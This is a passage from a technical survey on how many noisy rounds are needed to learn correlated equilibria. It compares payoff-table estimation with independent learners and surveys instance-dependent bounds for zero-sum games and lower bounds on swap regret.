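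$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat u_i(a) - \bar u_i(a)| \ge \eta\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\eta^2}.$$

The table has $M \cdot N^M$ entries, so the probability that any of them is off by η or more is at most $2M N^M e^{-2n\eta^2}$. This is at most δ if

$$n \ge \frac{\log(2M \cdot N^M/\delta)}{2\eta^2}.$$

The table below uses N = 10 and η = δ = 0.05, which gives a 0.1-CE with probability at least 95 per cent. The last column gives Jin and colleagues' bound for independent learners with the same accuracy and failure probability.

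| Players | Profiles | Draws per profile | Total rounds | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,798 | 180,000 | 9.4 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,340 | 2.3 million | 9.8 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2,858 | 29 million | 10.1 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,363 | 336 million | 10.3 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 5,804 | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 11.0 million |

The number of draws needed per profile grows slowly with the number of players, but each extra player multiplies the number of profiles by ten. At a million rounds per second, estimating the ten-player table would take nearly two years. Researchers call this growth the "curse of multiple agents", and the central program of Foster and colleagues avoids it.

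With two players, both bounds grow as N²/ε² up to logarithms, and the table method's bound is smaller only because its constant is 2 and the learners' is 100. A sharper analysis of the learners could remove this advantage, so I would not give the two-player row much weight. With more players, the exponents differ and constants matter much less.

Structure in the game can shrink the table. In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions, and a payoff depends only on the player's own action and how many of the others chose each action. Five players with ten actions each need to try only 2,002 combinations of counts instead of 100,000 profiles, which reduces the total from 336 million rounds to about 5 million. With ten players, the total is still about 310 million rounds.

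### Choosing an equilibrium

An analyst with a payoff table can choose which equilibrium to play by using the linear program to maximise any weighted sum of payoffs, such as the players' average. Independent learners can't choose the outcome of their play in this way.

The exact constraints can exclude good equilibria, however. Take the CE of Chicken that puts 1/3 on each profile except (Dare, Dare). Suppose the estimates are 0.75 for Daring against a Swerver, 0.55 for both Swerving, and 0.15 for Swerving against a driver who Dares, each off by 0.05. A driver told to Swerve then appears to gain by Daring:

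$$\tfrac13(0 - 0.15) + \tfrac13(0.75 - 0.55) \approx 0.017.$$

The program would reject a distribution that is an equilibrium of the real game.

Adding slack to the incentive constraints fixes this. For each player i and action b, a variable $s_i(b) \ge 0$ replaces the 0 on the right-hand side, subject to $\sum_b s_i(b) \le 2\eta$. The solutions are then the 2η-CEs of the estimated game, which include every true CE. The one with the highest estimated average payoff is a 4η-CE of the mean game, and its true average payoff is at most 2η below that of the best true CE, because the estimates can overstate the chosen distribution's average payoff by up to η and understate the best true CE's by up to η.

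The worst equilibrium is harder to estimate. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues point out that the worst Nash equilibrium of the estimated game can be arbitrarily better or worse than that of the true game, because a small change in payoffs can create or destroy an equilibrium. This makes it difficult to estimate the price of anarchy, which measures how much the players lose when each pursues its own interest.

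### Who has to see what

To fill in the table, someone has to know which profile produced each payoff. Independent learners do not need this.

If the players agree on a schedule that goes through all the profiles, each knows what the others are playing without watching them, as long as everyone follows it. Without a schedule, they can choose uniformly at random and record each other's actions. Some profiles will come up less often than others, so two players with ten actions each need about 195,000 rounds instead of 180,000. A player who neither has a schedule nor sees the others' actions learns only the average payoff of each of its own actions against the others' mixture, which is not enough for the linear program.

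Each player records only its own payoffs, so the players also have to pool their estimates. Then they need a mediator, or at least a shared random signal, to draw profiles from the solution. Measuring also lowers the players' payoffs. While two drivers cycle through the four cells of Chicken, each earns 0.375 on average, compared with 0.5 in the equilibrium above, and neither adjusts its play to what has been learned so far.

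### Games known only through a simulator

These difficulties mostly disappear when an analyst has a simulator and can choose every player's action and see every payoff. Researchers have used this approach, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, to study auctions, markets, poker and computer security, usually with a short list of ready-made strategies instead of every possible action. Simulations can be slow, however. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, by Michael Wellman, Karl Tuyls and Amy Greenwald, describes a supply-chain trading game in which one run took seven hours of processor time. At that rate, 1,800 draws of a single profile would take about a year and a half on one processor.

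In that game, much of the noise came from customer demand, which the simulator drew at random and the analysts could observe. They estimated how payoffs depended on demand and adjusted each result for the demand drawn. This technique, called control variates, cut the amount of simulation they needed by up to half.

The statistical theory began with a 2010 limit result by Yevgeniy Vorobeychik. According to the survey, it shows that the equilibria of the estimated and true games coincide with infinitely many samples. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as a result about precision, meaning that equilibria found in the estimated game become equilibria of the true one. The broader version can't hold for exact equilibria in every game. Suppose a player has two actions that both pay 0.5 on average. Every mixture of the two is optimal, but in a finite sample one of them nearly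 always has the higher average, so the estimated game has only one of these solutions, however large the sample.

Tuyls and colleagues replaced the limit with a finite number of samples by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each entry and correcting for the number of entries. Their correction assumed that the errors in different players' payoffs are independent. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues dropped this assumption by using the union bound, as in the calculation above. In their example, snow raises everyone's payoffs and rain lowers them, and only the weather draws have to be independent of each other. Their setting also lets an analyst test every profile under the same weather. Players in a repeated game cannot do this, because they see only one cell of a new payoff table each round.

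Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs, so it is wasteful when they vary little. Bennett's inequality uses the variance as well. If v is the largest variance of any entry, the count in the survey becomes

$$n \ge 2\log\frac{2M \cdot N^M}{\delta}\left(\frac{1}{3\eta} + \frac{v}{\eta^2}\right)$$

for payoffs between 0 and 1. With two players, ten actions and η = δ = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 requires 192 draws per profile instead of 1,798. A fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has v = 0.25, the largest possible variance, and the formula then gives 1,918, slightly worse than Hoeffding. An analyst who does not know v can estimate it from the same samples.

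Another approach removes the logarithm of the table size from the error bound. The analyst multiplies each simulation's payoffs by a random sign, +1 or −1, and finds the entry whose average is furthest from zero. The size of that average shows how large an error chance alone could produce somewhere in the table, and it is small when the entries rise and fall together. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues derive an error bound from this quantity, called a Rademacher average. At δ = 0.1, their bound can be tighter than Hoeffding's only if the table has at least 50 million entries. It also doesn't reduce the number of profiles to simulate, which is the larger problem.

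All these guarantees tend to be pessimistic. The survey works through an auction with two bidders and two bidding strategies, which is small enough to solve exactly. With 20 samples per profile and payoffs spread over a range of 28, even the variance-based bound allows errors of about 5.63 in the payoff table. It therefore guarantees only that a bidder would gain at most about 11 by deviating from the computed equilibrium, while the true gain was 0.01.

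The authors also tried the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data. They rebuilt the table and recomputed the gain 50 times. The mean gain was 0.24, and 95 per cent of the values were at most 0.72. The bootstrap is much more informative here, but it has no guarantee and can be too optimistic if the data miss a rare large payoff.

### Dropping profiles early

An analyst can measure some profiles less precisely than others. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues sample in batches, each twice as large as the last, and after each batch they stop sampling payoffs that can no longer matter. If a player appears to gain more than $2\hat\eta$ by deviating from a profile, where $\hat\eta$ is the current error bound, the true gain is positive and the profile is not a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. That player's payoff at that profile needs no further sampling.

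This rule is wrong for correlated equilibria. In Chicken, each driver gains 0.1 by Daring when both Swerve, so the rule would eventually drop (Swerve, Swerve), which has probability 1/3 in the equilibrium above. For mixed Nash equilibria, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues use a more cautious rule that drops an action only if another action beats it by more than $2\hat\eta$ whatever the other players do, then repeats the test among the remaining actions. The cautious rule is also safe for a CE, because a player told to play an action that is always worse than another would disobey. But it drops nothing in Chicken, where Daring is better against a driver who Swerves and Swerving is better against a driver who Dares.

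Cousins, Mishra and colleagues stop sampling an entry once its estimate is accurate enough, which happens sooner for entries with little noise. Every estimate ends up within the target error, so the method works for any kind of equilibrium, including CE.

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues compared batch sampling with equal sampling on 200 random games, giving both methods the same total number of draws. Equal sampling was slightly more accurate for tables of 8 and 24 entries, where batch sampling had few entries to drop. Batch sampling was more accurate for tables of 324 and 1,024 entries. The experiments covered only equilibria in fixed actions, so they used the rule that is unsafe for CE.

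*Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) points out that even for Nash equilibria, that rule may discard approximate equilibria, although it protects exact ones in pure strategies. The paper proposes modified rules that also protect approximate equilibria, and they clearly outperformed the rule based on accuracy alone.

### Zero-sum games and payoff gaps

The number of samples needed can also depend on how clear-cut the game is. Most results of this kind concern two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins what the other loses. A single matrix $A$ describes such a game, where $A_{ij}$ is the row player's average payoff when the players choose row $i$ and column $j$.

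These results target Nash equilibria, but in zero-sum games they carry over to CE. An ε-Nash equilibrium is always an ε-CE, because when players randomise independently, a player's recommendation contains no information about the opponent's action. Conversely, if D is an ε-CE of a zero-sum game, the players' separate action frequencies under D form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. Chicken is not zero-sum, so the conversion from CE to Nash fails there.

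The simplest case is a pure equilibrium, in which each player uses a fixed action. Its cell has the largest payoff in its column and the smallest in its row. Confirming such a cell in a 10 × 10 game requires comparing it with only 18 others. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the cell differs from each of the 18 by at least 0.2, then estimating all 19 cells to within 0.1 is enough. With δ = 0.05, this takes 332 draws per cell, or about 6,300 rounds. The result is an exact equilibrium, whatever the payoffs in the other 81 cells.

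This calculation assumes that someone has already guessed the right cell. In *Identify the Nash Equilibrium in Static Games with Random Payoffs* (2017), Zhou, Li and Zhu study how to find that cell. They treat each cell as a slot machine with an unknown payoff distribution and assume that the learner can query any cell. One of their algorithms uses confidence bounds to decide which cell to try next, and the other eliminates actions one after another. For a fixed game, the number of queries grows only as log(1/δ) times a constant that depends on the gaps between payoffs. They also prove a lower bound for games that have a pure equilibrium, but many games have no pure equilibrium.

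*Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) covers games in which the players have to randomise. The players see each other's actions and the same noisy outcome, and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution. The plug-in method needs 8 log(2mn/δ)/ε² draws of each cell of an m × n matrix to find an ε-Nash equilibrium. No method can improve on the 1/ε² rate for the worst matrix, but easier matrices need fewer draws.

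The reason is easiest to see in a 2 × 2 game with entries a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Suppose its only equilibrium is mixed. The row player plays the top row with probability x* and the column player plays the left column with probability y*. If they play x and y instead, the row player's average payoff is

$$V + \mathcal{D}\,(x - x^*)(y - y^*), \qquad \mathcal{D} = a - b - c + d,$$

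where V is the payoff in equilibrium, called the value of the game. After n draws of each cell, the estimates of x* and y* are off by roughly $1/(|\mathcal{D}|\sqrt n)$. The payoff contains the product of the two errors, so it is within about $1/(|\mathcal{D}|n)$ of V, which shrinks much faster than 1/√n.

A player's gain from deviating shrinks more slowly. If y is off, the row player can move to x = 0 or x = 1, so the gain is proportional to the error in y times the distance from x* to that end. This distance is short if x* is close to 0 or 1 and the error in y makes the nearer end the better one. Maiti and colleagues therefore shift the estimated matrix slightly before solving it, so that the error in y is in that direction.

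Let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column. Let $\Delta_2$ be the larger of min(|a − b|, |d − c|) and min(|a − c|, |d − b|). It takes about $\Delta_{\min}^{-2}$ draws to find out whether the equilibrium is mixed, and about $(\Delta_2/(\varepsilon\mathcal{D}))^2$ draws to estimate the mixture well enough for an ε-Nash equilibrium. The larger of these two numbers is the number of draws required, unless it exceeds $\varepsilon^{-2}$, in which case the plug-in method needs fewer. Every count is multiplied by log(1/δ). Maiti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can use fewer draws, up to logarithmic factors. If the players only want a payoff within ε of V, the second number becomes $1/(\varepsilon|\mathcal{D}|)$. The table evaluates these expressions for ε = 0.01, without constants or logarithms.

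| Matrix (top row; bottom row) | x* | Payoff within 0.01 of V | 0.01-Nash equilibrium | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0; 0, 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1.1, 1; 0, 1.1 | 0.92 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

A strategy pair whose payoff is close to V need not be an approximate CE, so the fourth column is the relevant one. The algorithm doesn't need to know the gaps in advance. It samples all four cells equally until the smallest estimated gap is at least ten times the current error bound, then decides how much longer to continue.

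For matrices with n rows and two columns, Maiti and colleagues must also find which two rows the equilibrium uses. This takes an additional $1/\Delta_g^2$ draws per cell, where $\Delta_g$ measures how much worse the best unused row is. They leave open larger matrices and correlated equilibria in games that are not zero-sum.

### Solving the linear program again and again

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, handle zero-sum matrices of any size, including those with several equilibria. Their learner chooses both players' actions, and sees a noisy payoff between −1 and 1 for the chosen cell. The method has two stages:

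1. It estimates the whole matrix and solves the linear program for the row player's strategy. Then it forbids one action at a time and solves the program again. If the optimal value stays the same, the equilibrium can do without that action. A similar test on the columns leaves a square block of d rows and d columns.
2. It samples only cells from this block and re-solves a system of d + 1 linear equations after every sample. Each time, it adjusts the equations to make up for the errors accumulated so far. The output is the average of all these solutions.

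For a matrix with K cells, the number of samples is of order

$$\left(\frac{K}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{K}{g^2}\right)\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon} + \frac{d^{15/2}}{\sigma^3}\cdot\frac{\log(K/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here g is the smallest non-zero change in the optimal value when some actions are forbidden, and σ and σ₀ measure how close the relevant systems of equations are to having no unique solution. For a fixed game, the count grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor.

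This does not contradict the lower bound of Maiti and colleagues, because the guarantee is weaker. Jiang and Zhang bound the bias, the distance between an equilibrium strategy and the output averaged over all possible runs. A single run can be further away. The proofs for independent learners also differ in whether they cover the average over reruns or the history that occurred. A mediator could rerun the method for each player and each recommendation so that the advice would follow an approximate equilibrium, but every piece of advice would need a full set of samples. Jiang and Zhang note that a high-probability guarantee also requires several runs.

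The constants are large as well. For the matrix 1, 0; 0, 1, we have d = 2 and σ = 1, and the sample size set in the algorithm's second stage is

$$4120 \cdot 2^{15/2} \cdot \frac{\log(4/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} \approx 450 \text{ million for } \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

The plug-in method needs about 1.6 million samples in total to find a 0.01-Nash equilibrium of the same game with δ = 0.05, and its guarantee holds for a single run. With these constants, the new method needs fewer samples only when ε is below about 0.00002.

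## Lower bounds: what no learner can avoid

In the worst games, every method above needs at least on the order of N/ε² noisy rounds to find an ε-CE, and most need more. A lower bound shows how many of these rounds any learner would need. Some lower bounds apply to the search for an equilibrium, others to a learner's regret or to the length of the record of play, and a bound on one does not always imply a bound on the others.

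### One good action among N

One player has N win-or-lose actions whose results don't depend on what anyone else plays, and every other player always gets a payoff of 0.5. In the fair version, every action wins with probability 1/2. In version i, action i wins with probability 1/2 + 4ε and every other action still wins with probability 1/2.

In version i, a player who always plays action i gains 4ε whenever the mediator recommends a different action. If D(i) is the probability that the mediator recommends i, an ε-CE must satisfy (1 − D(i)) × 4ε ≤ ε, so D(i) must be at least 3/4, and a learner that finds an ε-CE has therefore also found the good action.

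Suppose a learner plays T rounds and then outputs an ε-CE with probability at least 0.9, whichever version it faces. In the fair version, the N actions share T rounds of play and a total output probability of 1, so some action i gets, on average, at most 2T/N of the rounds and at most 2/N of the output probability. Version i differs from the fair version only in how often action i wins, and the learner rarely tries action i in the fair version. After n tries, action i has about 4εn extra wins in version i, while luck alone moves the count by about √n/2, so the learner can infer almost nothing from a few tries.

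A standard inequality from information theory (Pinsker's) makes this exact. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between the two versions by at most about 4ε√n, where n is the average number of tries of action i in the fair version. Applied to the output probability of i, this gives

$$0.9 \times 0.75 \;\le\; \frac{2}{N} + 4\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2T}{N}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \gtrsim \frac{N}{70\,\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ for large } N.$$

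With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.01, this is about 140,000 rounds. The constant is crude, but the order N/ε² is right.

The profitable deviation, "always play i", is a single fixed action, so the bound also holds for a CCE. It holds even if a central program controls all the players. Foster and colleagues show that such a program can find a CCE of a two-player game in about N/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is tight for that problem. Giving each player its own hidden action would not multiply the number of rounds by M, because all M players search at the same time.

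Foster and colleagues derive a general formula for lower bounds that avoids the need to construct hard games by hand. It measures how well a learner can tell apart the games that it might be facing. For two-player games it gives a lower bound of order N/ε, which is too small by a factor of 1/ε. They also prove that no formula based only on the games' average payoffs and the statistical distance between each pair of games can always give the right answer. Their proof constructs two families of two-player zero-sum games that match in these quantities, yet one family needs about 1/ε rounds and the other about 1/ε².

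### Exact payoff queries

If the learner could look up average payoffs directly, it would find the good action in the game above with N lookups, whatever ε is. It would still need on the order of N lookups, because when the hidden action pays 1 and all the others pay 0, a learner has to check about half the actions to have an even chance of finding the right one. So the factor N comes from searching and the factor 1/ε² from noise.

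Many theorems about equilibria use this noiseless model, in which an algorithm picks an action profile and sees its true payoffs. Peng and Rubinstein show that a randomised algorithm can find an ε-CE with MN(log(MN))^O(1/ε) such queries. For two players and a fixed ε, this number is proportional to N up to logarithmic factors, although the payoff table has N² profiles.

Lower bounds for exact queries also apply to noisy games, because a learner that works for every noisy game must also work when there is no noise, and then each round is one query. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2013) studies games with M players, two actions each, and payoffs of 0 or 1. In these games, a deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in M, even to find a distribution from which players could gain as much as 1/2 by deviating. Randomised algorithms need only about M log M queries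 when the allowed gain is a fixed small ε. A deterministic algorithm's queries are predictable, so one can design a game in which they are uninformative.

The two models also differ at ε = 0. With exact queries, an algorithm can read the whole table and solve the linear program. With noisy payoffs, no number of rounds guarantees an exact equilibrium. For any T, the good action's advantage can be so small that T rounds aren't enough to detect it, and any distribution that sometimes recommends another action is then not an exact equilibrium.

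### Fair coins and blocked actions

The search bound applies to both external and swap regret. Showing that swap regret is harder requires a situation where the player uses many actions and incurs regret on each one separately.

Blum and Mansour designed such an environment, which Ito reuses. Half of the N actions pay 0 or 1 with equal probability, redrawn each round, and the other half always pay 0.5. Once the player has used an action 8T/N times, that action pays 0 in every later round.

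Blocking forces the player to spread its choices across many actions. Since there are only T rounds, at most N/8 actions can reach the limit, so an unblocked action with payoff 0.5 is always available. A player who on average uses blocked actions in at least T/16 rounds has a swap regret of at least T/32. A player who uses them less often than this will use at least N/16 different actions at least T/(4N) times each, with probability at least 1/2.

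Now take one of those actions and the n rounds in which the player chose it. The player won about n/2 of them. Each coin-tossing alternative would also have won n/2 on average, but the luckiest of many alternatives would have won about n/2 + √(n log N), up to a constant. Swapping the action for that alternative looks profitable in hindsight. Summing over order N actions with n of order T/N gives

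$$N \times \sqrt{\frac{T}{N}\log N} = \sqrt{TN\log N}.$$

The luckiest alternative may be blocked. Blum and Mansour allowed for the worst case, in which the N/8 luckiest alternatives are always the blocked ones, and so obtained only √(TN). Ito proves that this can't happen for most of the player's actions at once, because each action has its own set of lucky alternatives while the blocked actions are the same for all of them. This improves the lower bound to √(TN log N).

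Ito's theorem requires N ≥ 2⁶⁴ and

$$4N\log N \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{N^{3/2}}{2^8\log N},$$

and its constant is 2⁻¹¹. For the smallest allowed N, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ actions, T runs from about 3 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²⁴ rounds. The average regret that the theorem guarantees is at most 0.00024 anywhere in its range. These numbers are far from any real game, and the theorem matters for the shape of the formula. The upper limit on T comes from a step in the proof that covers all $N^T$ possible sequences of choices. Ito notes that a small change raises the limit to nearly N², and conjectures that one can drop it. The older bound of √(TN) holds over a much wider range, up to about 10¹³ rounds for 10,000 actions.

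Both bounds hold with full-information feedback as well as bandit feedback. With full information they are tight, because known learners achieve √(TN log N).

### Regret that comes from luck

The coin-toss argument gives a lower bound on realised-payoff regret, but it doesn't show that players need many rounds to reach an equilibrium of the mean game. Without the blocking, if a fair coin toss determines the payoff of each of the N actions in every round, whatever anybody plays, then every action has a mean payoff of 0.5. No swap can raise a player's mean payoff, so its mean-payoff regret is zero however it plays.

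The player's realised-payoff regret is not zero. Suppose the player cycles through ten actions for 1,000 rounds, using each one 100 times. The number of wins in 100 tosses has a standard deviation of 5, and the best of ten independent counts is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So the best-looking replacement for each action would have won about 7.7 more rounds, or about 77 more across all ten actions. The table compares ways of computing regret in this game.

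| Measure, over 1,000 rounds | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| External regret on the draws | 24 |
| Swap regret on the draws, for the actions played | 77 |
| Swap regret on the draws, for a player who mixes uniformly, judged by its probabilities | 24 |
| Swap regret on the averages | 0 |

In the third row, every action has the same weight in every round, so the best replacement is the same for all ten actions and swap regret equals external regret. Swap regret rises from 24 to 77 because chance makes different replacements best in the rounds belonging to different actions.

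For large N, chance alone gives an average swap regret of about √(N log N/(2T)). With the sharper constant, the union bound over all $N^N$ swap functions guaranteed that realised and mean regret were within η of each other after about 2N log N/η² rounds. Chance separates them by at least η until about N log N/(2η²) rounds, so the union bound overstates the number of rounds needed by a factor of at most about four.

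The same holds in the environment with blocked actions if the coins are payoff noise. A learner that uses each action T/N times never encounters a blocked action. Every action it could have switched to averages at most 0.5, so its mean-payoff swap regret is zero. Ito's bound still applies to its realised-payoff regret. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a learner whose mean-payoff swap regret is much smaller than √(TN log N).

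The coins could also be an opponent's moves. Suppose the opponent has enough actions that its choice settles which of the player's actions win, and it picks its action at random. The payoffs are then a fixed function of the action profile, with no noise to average away. The lucky replacement would have been better against the moves the opponent made, so the record of play is not an ε-CE for small ε. A mediator who drew from that record would let the player infer something about the opponent's move. The average of the players' mixed strategies can still be an equilibrium, since it does not depend on which moves they drew.

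Another limit applies when the opponents do not change their behaviour. Suppose they use the same mixed strategy in every round, and average the payoffs over their random choices as well as over the noise. Action b then has the same average payoff μ(b) in every round. The best replacement for any action is the one with the highest μ, so one constant swap function is best for all of them:

$$\max_{\varphi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mu(\varphi(a^t)) - \mu(a^t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\max_b \mu(b) - \mu(a^t)\big].$$

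The right-hand side is external regret. Against such opponents, an external-regret bandit learner reaches average regret ε in about N/ε² rounds, which is the best possible. Any proof that learning a correlated equilibrium takes more rounds must use opponents whose behavior differs between the rounds where the player uses different actions.

### A schedule fixed in advance

Blum and Mansour's environment reacts to the player, and its argument fails for a player judged by its probabilities. Dagan and colleagues removed both restrictions. Their adversary draws all its payoffs before play begins, and their bound covers learners with full information who are judged by their probabilities. It states that some adversary forces an average swap regret of at least ε whenever, up to constants,

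$$T \le \min\left\{\exp\big(\varepsilon^{-1/6}\big),\ \frac{N}{\varepsilon^2\log^{12}N}\right\}.$$

To bring swap regret below ε, a learner needs either about N/ε² rounds or a number of rounds exponential in a power of 1/ε. No learner can therefore do this in a number of rounds polynomial in both log N and 1/ε.

The construction uses a binary tree. With eight rounds, for example, the tree has eight leaves, and round t corresponds to the path from the root to leaf t. In each round, the adversary picks one vertex on the path, choosing the root with probability 0.1, its child with probability 0.2, the next vertex with probability 0.3 and the leaf with probability 0.4. The player also names a vertex and wins if the two match. Naming a deeper vertex on the path gives a better chance of winning, but deeper vertices stay on the path for fewer rounds.

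Suppose the player names the root in the first four rounds. The root's left child is on the path in all four and its payoff is 0.1 higher per round, so the player's regret for not naming it is 0.4. The player can cancel this regret by continuing to name the root in rounds 5 to 8. The left child is off the path in those rounds and its payoff is 0, so replacing the root with it would lower the player's total payoff by 0.4.

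Dagan and colleagues prevent the cancellation by giving each vertex two actions, the original and a twin. Halfway through the path's time at a vertex, the adversary tosses a coin it prepared in advance. On heads, the twin gives the payoffs from then on and the original gives none. If the root switches to its twin after round 4 and the left child did not switch after round 2, then the root's original action has earned less than the left child's in every round where either could give a payoff. This happens with probability 1/4. The player can't tell in the first four rounds whether it will happen, and afterwards it is too late to undo the regret.

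In the full proof, every action that the player names X times has a replacement that would have earned about X more, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret falls only as a power of 1/log T. When there are too few actions for a tree with T leaves, the adversary uses N/4 leaves and stays at each for 4T/N rounds. It also tosses a coin each round to decide which of the leaf's two actions can win. The player then regrets not having named whichever of the two actions was luckier, and the total regret is about √(NT), as with the coins above.

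Here the coins can come from an opponent's moves instead of payoff noise. The adversary's vertex can be the move of a second player with N actions, and the first player wins when the two moves match. Because the payoffs are fixed, realised-payoff regret equals mean-payoff regret, and the bound limits what any learner can guarantee in the mean game against an arbitrary opponent. It does not limit players who all use good learning rules, because the opponent in the construction follows a prescribed strategy instead of learning.

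The exponent depends on the proof. If the adversary can react to the player, Dagan and colleagues improve ε^(−1/6) to ε^(−1/3) by a different and simpler construction. Peng and Rubinstein independently proved a bound for an adversary fixed in advance, with total swap regret at least of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{T}{\log T},\ \sqrt{N^{1-o(1)}\,T}\right\}.$$

With many actions, the average regret is then at least about 1/log T, so reaching an average regret of ε takes a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε. The known full-information learner needs a number of rounds of the same form, apart from how log N enters. With the constant set to 1, the average regret stays above 0.1 for 22,000 rounds and above 0.05 for 485 million. Dagan and colleagues' formula gives a much weaker bound for games of ordinary size. For ε = 0.1, its second term exceeds one round only when N is above roughly 10¹⁷.

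Kontogiannis and colleagues use the same trees to extend a related theorem to combinatorial bandits, showing that structure in the action set does not remove the problem. For some action sets built from d elements, no learner has swap regret of order $T^p$ with p < 1 as long as T is much smaller than exp(d). Their own learner's average regret, which falls only about as fast as 1/log T, is therefore of roughly the right form. However, the theorem's limit on T contains $d^{1/14}$, which is only about 1.3 when d = 50, so the theorem gives no useful bound at that size.

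### Records that are too short

One can also ask how long the record of play must be before it could be an approximate equilibrium, even if the players know the payoff table and cooperate. For two players, the answer comes from the theorem of Soleymani and colleagues that some games have no ε-CE on fewer than about log²N/ε⁴ profiles. In its general form, every distribution on at most k profiles of such a game, for k up to √N, lets some player gain at least

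$$c\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log N}}{k^{1/4}}\right\}$$

by a swap function, where c is a constant.

The hard game is an N × N table whose entries are set by independent fair coin tosses before play and then stay fixed. If the players choose an entry that came up heads, the row player wins and the column player loses, and if it came up tails, the reverse happens.

Suppose the row player can infer from its recommendation that the opponent will play one of ten columns. With a million rows, about 1,000 win against all ten. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten columns, and the probability that any of them has no such row is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. So the row player can always switch to a row that is certain to win. More generally, if the recommendation leaves s equally likely columns, the best row's probability of winning exceeds one half by a margin of order √(log N/s). To keep this margin below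 ε, every recommendation must leave at least about log N/ε² possible columns.

The same requirement applies to the column player. Each recommended row must occur with at least s columns, and each of those columns with at least s rows, which gives at least s² profiles, or log²N/ε⁴. In a CCE, the players choose their deviations before hearing any advice, so s profiles with s different rows and s different columns can be enough.

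This sketch assumes equal probabilities, but a mediator could put most of the probability on a few profiles and spread the rest thinly. The main task in the proof by Soleymani and colleagues is to cover every such distribution at once. They add the two players' regrets. In a zero-sum game the average payoffs cancel, which leaves the sum, over all recommendations, of what the best reply to each would earn. A random table makes that sum large for every distribution on few profiles.

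No learner can therefore reach an ε-CE through its record of play in fewer than about log²N/ε⁴ rounds of such a game, because each round adds at most one profile. The bound does not apply to the average of the players' mixed strategies, since two players who each mix independently over s actions cover s² profiles in a single round. This is how a full-information learner can succeed in very few rounds when N is large. The bound adds little for players with noisy bandit feedback, who need many more rounds anyway.

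### Nash equilibria with many players

Independent learners need few rounds in games with many players, but this depends on the target being a correlated equilibrium. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) considers M players with two actions each and a strict form of approximate Nash equilibrium, in which every action a player uses must be within ε of the player's best reply. For a fixed ε, any algorithm, even a randomised one, needs a number of exact payoff queries exponential in M to find such an equilibrium. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε the same holds under the ordinary definition, in which a player's average gain from deviating is at most ε.

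Foster and colleagues use these results to bound the number of noisy rounds. Their hard games also give each player two deviations. In these games, a central program that plays fewer than exponentially many rounds ends with a strategy profile in which the players' possible gains from deviating add up to a total proportional to M, so the average player still has a constant incentive to deviate.

Finding a Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many rounds, but checking a proposed one takes only about N/ε² rounds per player, up to logarithmic factors. Each player in turn tries all of its actions while the others play their parts of the proposed equilibrium. A CE can be found without an exponential search.

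The difference shows up with only two players. Peng and Rubinstein point out that approximate Nash equilibrium needs a number of exact queries nearly proportional to N², even at a fixed ε, so an algorithm can hardly do better than read the whole table. Their algorithm for ε-CE reads only a small part of it. *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) reports a result by Fearnley and Savani that the strict kind of Nash equilibrium takes order N² queries at a high accuracy of ε = 1/(3N), even in simple two-player games where one player wins exactly when the other loses.

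### Between N and N²

For bandit players who need a small ε, the best upper bound is of order N²/ε², and the lower bounds are of order N/ε², with at most an extra logarithm. With 1,000 actions, ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the upper bound is 10 billion rounds and the lower bound is 10 million. Dagan and colleagues closed the gap, up to logarithms, only for fixed ε.

The upper bound has hardly improved in twenty years. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives Stoltz's 2005 rate of N√T, up to logarithms, as the best known, and gives a matching lower bound only for full feedback. Ito later removed the logarithm.

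*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (February 2026) proves that a learner whose strategies form a general convex set in d dimensions can be forced to have swap regret of order d√T, where the swaps are linear maps of the strategy. This does not imply an N√T lower bound for normal-form games, because the convex sets that force this regret are not sets of probabilities over N actions. A full-information learner choosing such probabilities achieves swap regret of order √(TN log N), and the paper presents its bound as a strict separation between the two cases.

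A natural way to prove that N² is necessary would be to give each of the N actions its own best replacement, hidden among N candidates. If a player could learn about an action's replacement only in rounds when it used that action, it would need N/ε² rounds per action and N²/ε² in total. But a learner can share observations between actions, as Blum and Mansour's does when it passes each payoff to all N copies. BanditTreeSwap avoids the N² for fixed ε by keeping the player's behaviour constant over long blocks. The opponent also chooses its move before seeing the player's, so a player who mixes over many actions faces the same payoffs whichever one it draws. A proof for small ε would need an opponent that makes the player change its behaviour often enough that neither method helps.

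## How fast learners converge against each other, with and without noise

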